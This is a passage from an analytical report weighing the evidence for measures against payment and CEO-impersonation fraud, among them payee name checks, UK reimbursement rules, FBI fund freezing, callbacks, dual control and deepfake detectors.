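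Neither trial measured payments. A click takes a second, while a transfer usually takes several steps and gives a clerk more time to think. The trials also tested whether people could recognise a fake, not whether they would follow a rule to call a supplier before changing its bank details. Training people in a procedure may work much better, but these results give no reason to assume that it does.

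### Training people to question a superior

If employees pay because they don't dare to challenge the boss, a company might do better to train them to speak up. Airlines have for decades taught crews to raise concerns and captains to listen, as part of crew resource management. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major accidents involving crew errors and found that in 31 of them, crew members had failed to monitor or challenge one another's mistakes.

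Salas, Wilson and colleagues (2006) reviewed evaluations of this training in *Does Crew Resource Management Training Work?* Trainees generally liked it and often worked together better in simulators, but the reviewers couldn't establish whether it had made flying safer. Accidents are so rare that even a very good programme might not measurably reduce them, and improvements in aircraft and procedures could also have explained any fall.

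Two experiments in medicine show why study design matters. Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) taught 40 trainee anaesthetists to challenge a questionable decision twice before taking further action. The trainees challenged senior doctors more often in a second simulated operation than in the first, but the study had no untrained group, so practice alone could have made them bolder. Raemer and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 71 practising anaesthetists to a workshop on speaking up or to a control group, and the workshop made no detectable difference to their behaviour in a simulated operation. Experienced doctors may be harder to change than trainees, but the randomised result is more reliable.

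Even effective training of this kind would help only employees who have doubts. A co-pilot can see from the instruments that the captain is flying too low, but a clerk who believes she is talking to the chief executive may see nothing wrong with the payment. About half of Hofling's nurses said they hadn't noticed the overdose, so more courage would not have led them to question it.

### Payee name checks in Britain

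Britain's name check, Confirmation of Payee, began in 2019 with the largest banks. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week* calls it a "significant success story". Banks make more than 2 million checks a day, and the service covers over 99% of transfers through Faster Payments, Britain's main system for instant payments. These figures show how widely the check is used, but the regulator gives no estimate of the losses it has prevented.

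A name check should work against some frauds and not others. If a clerk means to pay a supplier but has the criminal's account number, the names usually won't match. If she means to pay the criminal, for instance for a car that doesn't exist, they will. UK Finance divides scams along the same line, which allows a rough comparison:

| Losses | 2020 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim meant to pay someone else | £220.3m | £139.3m | −37% |
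| Of which invoice and mandate scams | £68.8m | £41.3m | −40% |
| Of which CEO scams | £4.8m | £5.6m | +17% |
| Victim meant to pay the criminal | £200.5m | £437.2m | +118% |

The overall pattern is what we would expect if name checks work, but it isn't proof. The comparable figures start in 2020, after the largest banks had begun to use the check, and banks also added other warnings and ran publicity campaigns about impersonation during these years.

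Displacement is another difficulty. If name checks drove criminals from fake invoices to fake investments, the table would show a fall in one and a rise in the other, even though victims as a whole were no better off. But displacement could account for at most about a third of the rise, because losses in the first group fell by £81 million while losses in the second rose by £237 million.

The Payment Systems Regulator's *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022) provides slightly more direct evidence. It reports "some evidence" that the check had slowed the growth of certain scams, and that less fraudulent money was arriving at banks that had introduced it. The comparison between banks is useful, but criminals could have opened their accounts at banks without the check. Almost every bank in Britain now takes part, so criminals there have little opportunity to do this.

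Losses to CEO scams were slightly higher in 2025 than in 2020, although the number of cases fell from 357 to 197. These totals are small enough for a few large frauds to change them. Still, name checks are likely to help less against CEO scams, because a fake chief executive usually asks for a payment to a company the clerk has never heard of and can supply the correct name for the criminals' account. The check then shows a match, which could reassure the clerk.

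To prevent a loss, a warning also has to change what the payer does. Portland's treasurer noticed that the account name was wrong but still released the money. Name checks would protect a company better if a mismatch automatically blocked the payment until someone called the supplier.

### Name checks in the Netherlands and the EU

The most impressive figure comes from SurePay, which sells name checks and has the most to gain from the result. Its chief executive says in PYMNTS's *SurePay, SEPAmail.eu and StreamMind Target Cross-Border Payments Fraud* that its Dutch customers have had an 81% drop in reported scams since 2017 and a 67% drop in misdirected payments. Without a comparison group or a list of the scams included, we can't tell how much of the 81% drop the checks caused.

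*IBAN-name check*, a report by PwC's consulting arm Strategy&, describes a Dutch bank where domestic invoice fraud fell significantly after the bank introduced the check. Fraudulent payments then shifted to cross-border transfers, which the check didn't cover. This suggests that companies should take particular care when a domestic supplier suddenly asks for payment to a foreign account.

The EU's requirement was supposed to close part of this gap. Name checks became compulsory across the euro payments area on 9 October 2025, as Projective Group's *Instant payments after the IPR deadline* describes. By early November, 2,785 payment firms had joined the common scheme for these checks, according to nocash.ro's *EPC's Verification of Payee scheme* (2025).

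It is too early to say whether fraud has fallen since name checks became a requirement. The European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) puts fraud in the European Economic Area at €4.2 billion in 2024, up from €3.5 billion in 2023, and reports that manipulation of payers is increasing. Both figures predate the requirement and can serve as a baseline. In Ireland, fraud rose by 27% to €179 million in 2025 (Central Bank of Ireland, *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025*, 2026). The requirement applied for less than three months of that year, so the rise is no evidence that name checks failed.

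False alarms could weaken the European system. The Euro Banking Association's *Verification of Payee* explains that abbreviations, aliases and complicated account structures can cause a mismatch on a genuine payment, and that frequent mismatches may teach payers to ignore the warnings. According to the Central Bank of Ireland's figures, about one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent. At that rate, a check that flagged every fraud but also 1% of genuine payments would produce about 100 false alarms for every fraud.

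### Making banks share the loss

Since 7 October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people whom criminals trick into sending a domestic payment, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost. Receiving banks had generally paid nothing before, so they had little financial reason to look for criminals among their own customers.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that the value of scams sent over Faster Payments was about 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, after seasonal adjustment. That is a fall of £73 million a year.

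UK Finance, by contrast, reports that losses to all scams of this kind rose by 19% in 2025. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* explains that Frontier dates a scam by when the payment happened, while UK Finance dates it by when the bank closed the claim. Victims of investment scams can take more than a year to realise they were defrauded, which means many of the 2025 claims concern older payments. Frontier counted only scams that victims reported within six months, so its 21% figure may not apply to frauds that take longer to discover.

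It's harder to say how much of the fall the rule caused, because it applied to every bank at once and left no control group. Frontier relies partly on differences between banks. The five that had received the most scam money relative to their total payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%. The banks with the highest rates had the most to lose under the new rule, so we would expect this pattern if the rule worked. But unusually high rates tend to fall towards the average anyway, though probably not by this much.

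Two other changes make the result harder to interpret, because either could also have reduced fraud. Frontier Economics notes that banks could hold suspicious payments for longer from 30 October 2024, and that the regulator had extended name checks to more firms in 2023 and 2024. However, banks said in interviews that the reimbursement rule had prompted or accelerated many of their improvements, so the rule probably contributed to the result.

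Some of the fraud may have moved. Losses on international payments, which the rule doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. That increase would cancel more than half of the £73 million if the rule caused all of it. Scams involving payments to cryptocurrency exchanges also grew, from about £59 million to £153 million, but they had been rising since early 2023 and many are already counted in Frontier's main figures.

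The rule's estimated net benefit depends on which changes in fraud are attributed to it. Banks spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Including a likely £18 million fall in scams that victims hadn't yet reported and a £39 million rise in international fraud changes this to between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier thinks the true benefit is larger, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule.

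Little evidence suggests that the promise of a refund made people careless. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew about the refund rule. Banks rejected just 3% of claims by value on the ground that the customer had been too careless, but this is weaker evidence because the banks told Frontier that the test for carelessness was hard to apply.

The rule covers only individuals, small charities and businesses with fewer than ten staff, so most companies that a fake executive might target get no refund. Larger companies could still benefit if receiving banks become better at finding criminals' accounts. UK Finance reports that losses on business accounts fell by 11% in 2025, to £75.6 million, but the number of cases rose by 13%, so the fall may just mean that there were fewer very large cases.

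Unlike the other measures, refunds shift losses from victims to banks, while the criminal keeps the money. They can reduce total losses only if banks work harder to prevent fraud so that they have fewer refunds to pay.

### Nacha's monitoring rules

Nacha's fraud-monitoring rules took effect in two stages, on 20 March and 22 June 2026. No results are available yet. AFP (2026) surveyed companies in January about 2025, and the FBI's latest annual report also covers 2025.

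When results appear, comparing them with earlier years could overstate the rules' effect. Among the companies AFP surveyed, the share reporting that criminals had used BEC to target ACH credits, in which the payer sends the money, fell from 50% in 2024 to 31% in 2025, before the rules took effect. The share for wire transfers, which Nacha doesn't regulate, also fell, from 63% to 49%. A fair evaluation would have to show that fraud through ACH fell by more than fraud through wires, and that criminals hadn't just moved from one to the other.

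### How much stolen money can the FBI freeze?

The FBI's recovery team has an unusually clear success rate. In 2025 it was 58%, or $679 million of the $1.164 billion at stake in 3,900 incidents. But the team can work only with victims who report the fraud with full details of the transfer while there is still money to find, which most victims don't do.

The process is selective, according to the FBI's totals. The team would have handled fewer than one in six of that year's BEC complaints even if all 3,900 incidents had been BEC, which they weren't. The average incident involved about $298,000, more than twice the average BEC loss. The frozen money would have equalled only 22% of reported BEC losses even if all of it had belonged to BEC victims.

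British figures for CEO scams are less selective, because they cover every confirmed case that UK Finance's members report. Victims got back 20% of their losses in 2025, and between 19% and 38% in each of the five years before that. The two countries' figures are compatible if a minority of victims report quickly. Suppose that the fast fifth of victims recover 58% of their money and the rest recover 10%, with everyone losing the same amount:

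Share recovered: 0.20 × 58% + 0.80 × 10% ≈ 20%

Banks might have frozen some of the money without the FBI, so the 58% also doesn't measure the effect of the FBI's work. In one case from August 2025, a couple buying a home had sent more than $449,000 to criminals posing as their lawyers. Their real lawyers couldn't get an answer from the receiving bank. When the FBI asked, the bank confirmed that the full sum was still in the account and on hold, but it may have placed the hold before the FBI contacted it.

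Reporting a scam can also protect later victims. After a Missouri home buyer complained in March 2025, the FBI got the receiving account frozen. Its owner was another scam victim, whom criminals had told to send $1 million to Hong Kong. The following month, a city government in Oregon wired more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the freeze, the receiving bank asked the city's bank whether the instructions were valid. They weren't, and the bank recalled the money.

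AFP's survey suggests that larger companies tend to recover more of what they lose to payments fraud. Among American companies that suffered such fraud in 2025, 24% of those with annual revenue under $1 billion recovered nothing, and another 24% recovered less than a tenth. For larger companies, the figures were 19% and 12%. AFP attributes the difference to larger companies' better systems for detecting and escalating fraud. Larger companies may also have closer relationships with their banks, or lose money in ways that are easier to reverse.

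### Why callbacks look better than the evidence for them

Finance staff strongly believe in callbacks. AFP asked 465 of them which measures against BEC their organisations used and how well each one worked:

| Measure | Use it | "Very effective" | "Effective" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling a known contact on a number from official records | 94% | 63% | 31% |
| A policy of verifying changes to invoices and bank details | 96% | 58% | 33% |
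| Senior sign-off above a threshold | 94% | 52% | 32% |
| Training staff to spot fraudulent emails | 96% | 42% | 42% |

The last row is a good reason to distrust the other rows. Eighty-four percent of respondents rated training as effective or very effective, although the large trials found that common forms of training barely help. AFP's respondents may have had better training than the hospital staff, but more likely, people find it hard to judge a measure's effect from their own experience.

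Callbacks are also so common that there are few organisations without them to use as a comparison. If 6% of the 465 respondents worked somewhere without callbacks, that is about 28 organisations. These probably differ in other ways too, such as having fewer staff or making fewer payments.

Asking only companies that caught a fraud would be even less informative. If callbacks stopped 90 of every 100 frauds at one group of companies and 30 of every 100 at another, every company that caught a fraud this way would truthfully report that the callback worked, so the two groups would look the same. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know how many frauds got past the callback and how many of the frauds it caught a bank or an email filter would have stopped anyway.

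One AFP respondent's story shows how badly a company's record can mislead. Someone posing as a client emailed new bank details, and the accounts payable team called the number in the email to confirm them. The company's system didn't save the new details correctly, so the payment went to the real client. When the criminal complained, the company sent a wire, which came back because the criminal's account couldn't accept wires. A survey would count the company as a callback user that avoided a loss, even though the callback failed to catch the fraud.

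There is even less evidence that dual control reduces losses. AFP asked about sign-off by senior managers, which isn't quite the same, and respondents rated it a little lower than callbacks. In another respondent's case, a criminal took over a supplier's mailbox and sent fake invoices that passed "all approval steps". This fits the earlier point that a second approver adds little without new information, but one case isn't enough to tell how often approvers catch fraud.

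Public audits are more detailed. In Ottawa, Portland and Baltimore, the audits or released records show exactly which check was missing or went wrong. But auditors usually arrive after a loss, so they don't examine cities where a clerk made a proper verification call and nothing happened, or cities that never call anyone and have been lucky. The audits are good evidence of how controls fail, but we can't calculate a failure rate from them.

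Insurers are better placed to measure this because they can ask companies about their controls and later see their claims. No insurer appears to have published a comparison of losses with and without callbacks. Such a comparison would need care, because a company may promise callbacks on an application form and then not make them. The insurer would probably find out only after a claim, so it would again learn only about the failures.

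No published controlled study seems to have tested either callbacks or dual control against payment fraud. If 1% of companies pay a fraudster each year and callbacks halve that, a trial that relied on real losses would need about 4,700 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial that used simulated fraud could be much smaller. If 10% of fake requests to change bank details got through normally and 3% got through with callbacks, about 190 requests per group would be enough.

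We don't need a trial to know that callbacks can work, though. An employee who reaches the real supplier on a reliable number and asks about the new account will nearly always expose the fraud. We don't know how often busy employees make the call, use the right number and reach the right person. A company can measure this by sending fake requests to its own staff and counting the calls.

### Deepfake detectors

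Deepfake detection software has been tested often, but the tests measure accuracy, not losses. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on deepfakes that people had encountered on social media and elsewhere in 2024. On a standard measure, freely available detectors scored 50% lower for video and 48% lower for audio than they had on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better but were still less accurate than human forensic analysts.

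Fakes and detectors have both improved since then, so these figures may not describe the newest products. A company should ask for results on recent recordings made under realistic conditions, such as over a compressed phone line, and for the share of genuine calls that the software wrongly flags. As with payee name checks, even a small share could produce far more false alarms than real warnings.

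A very accurate detector would still miss many executive frauds. At Fideuram, for instance, the supposed chief executive communicated only in writing, and the chairman's request to the head of finance was genuine. A detector also can't help when the whole fraud happens by email.

### The evidence for each measure

The table runs from the strongest evidence about a measure's effect to the weakest, whether or not the effect is large.

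| Measure | Link in the loss formula | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to spot phishing | Acceptance of the identity | Randomised trial with about 19,500 employees: 1.7% lower failure rate | Measured clicks, not payments |
| Training to question superiors | Action, given acceptance | Small randomised medical trial: no detectable effect | No test with finance staff |
| UK reimbursement rule | Controls at banks; share not recovered by the victim | Before-and-after comparison: scam value 21% lower | No control group; excludes most companies |
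| Payee name checks | Controls | British losses from redirected payments 37% lower in 2025 than in 2020 | Other changes at the same time; displacement |
| Fast reporting and freezing | Share not recovered | FBI records: 58% frozen in 3,900 incidents | Selected cases; unknown what banks would have frozen anyway |
| Staff reporting | Acceptance, among later targets | 15-month company study: fast, sustained reporting | Little use if criminals contact one person |
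| Callbacks | Controls | Failures in public audits; 63% of users call them very effective | No controlled study or published claims comparison |
| Dual control | Controls | Failures in public audits; ratings of senior sign-off | No measured catch rate for deceived colleagues |
| Deepfake detectors | Acceptance of the identity | Accuracy tests on real-world fakes from 2024 | No data on losses |
| Nacha's 2026 rules | Controls | None yet | No published outcomes |
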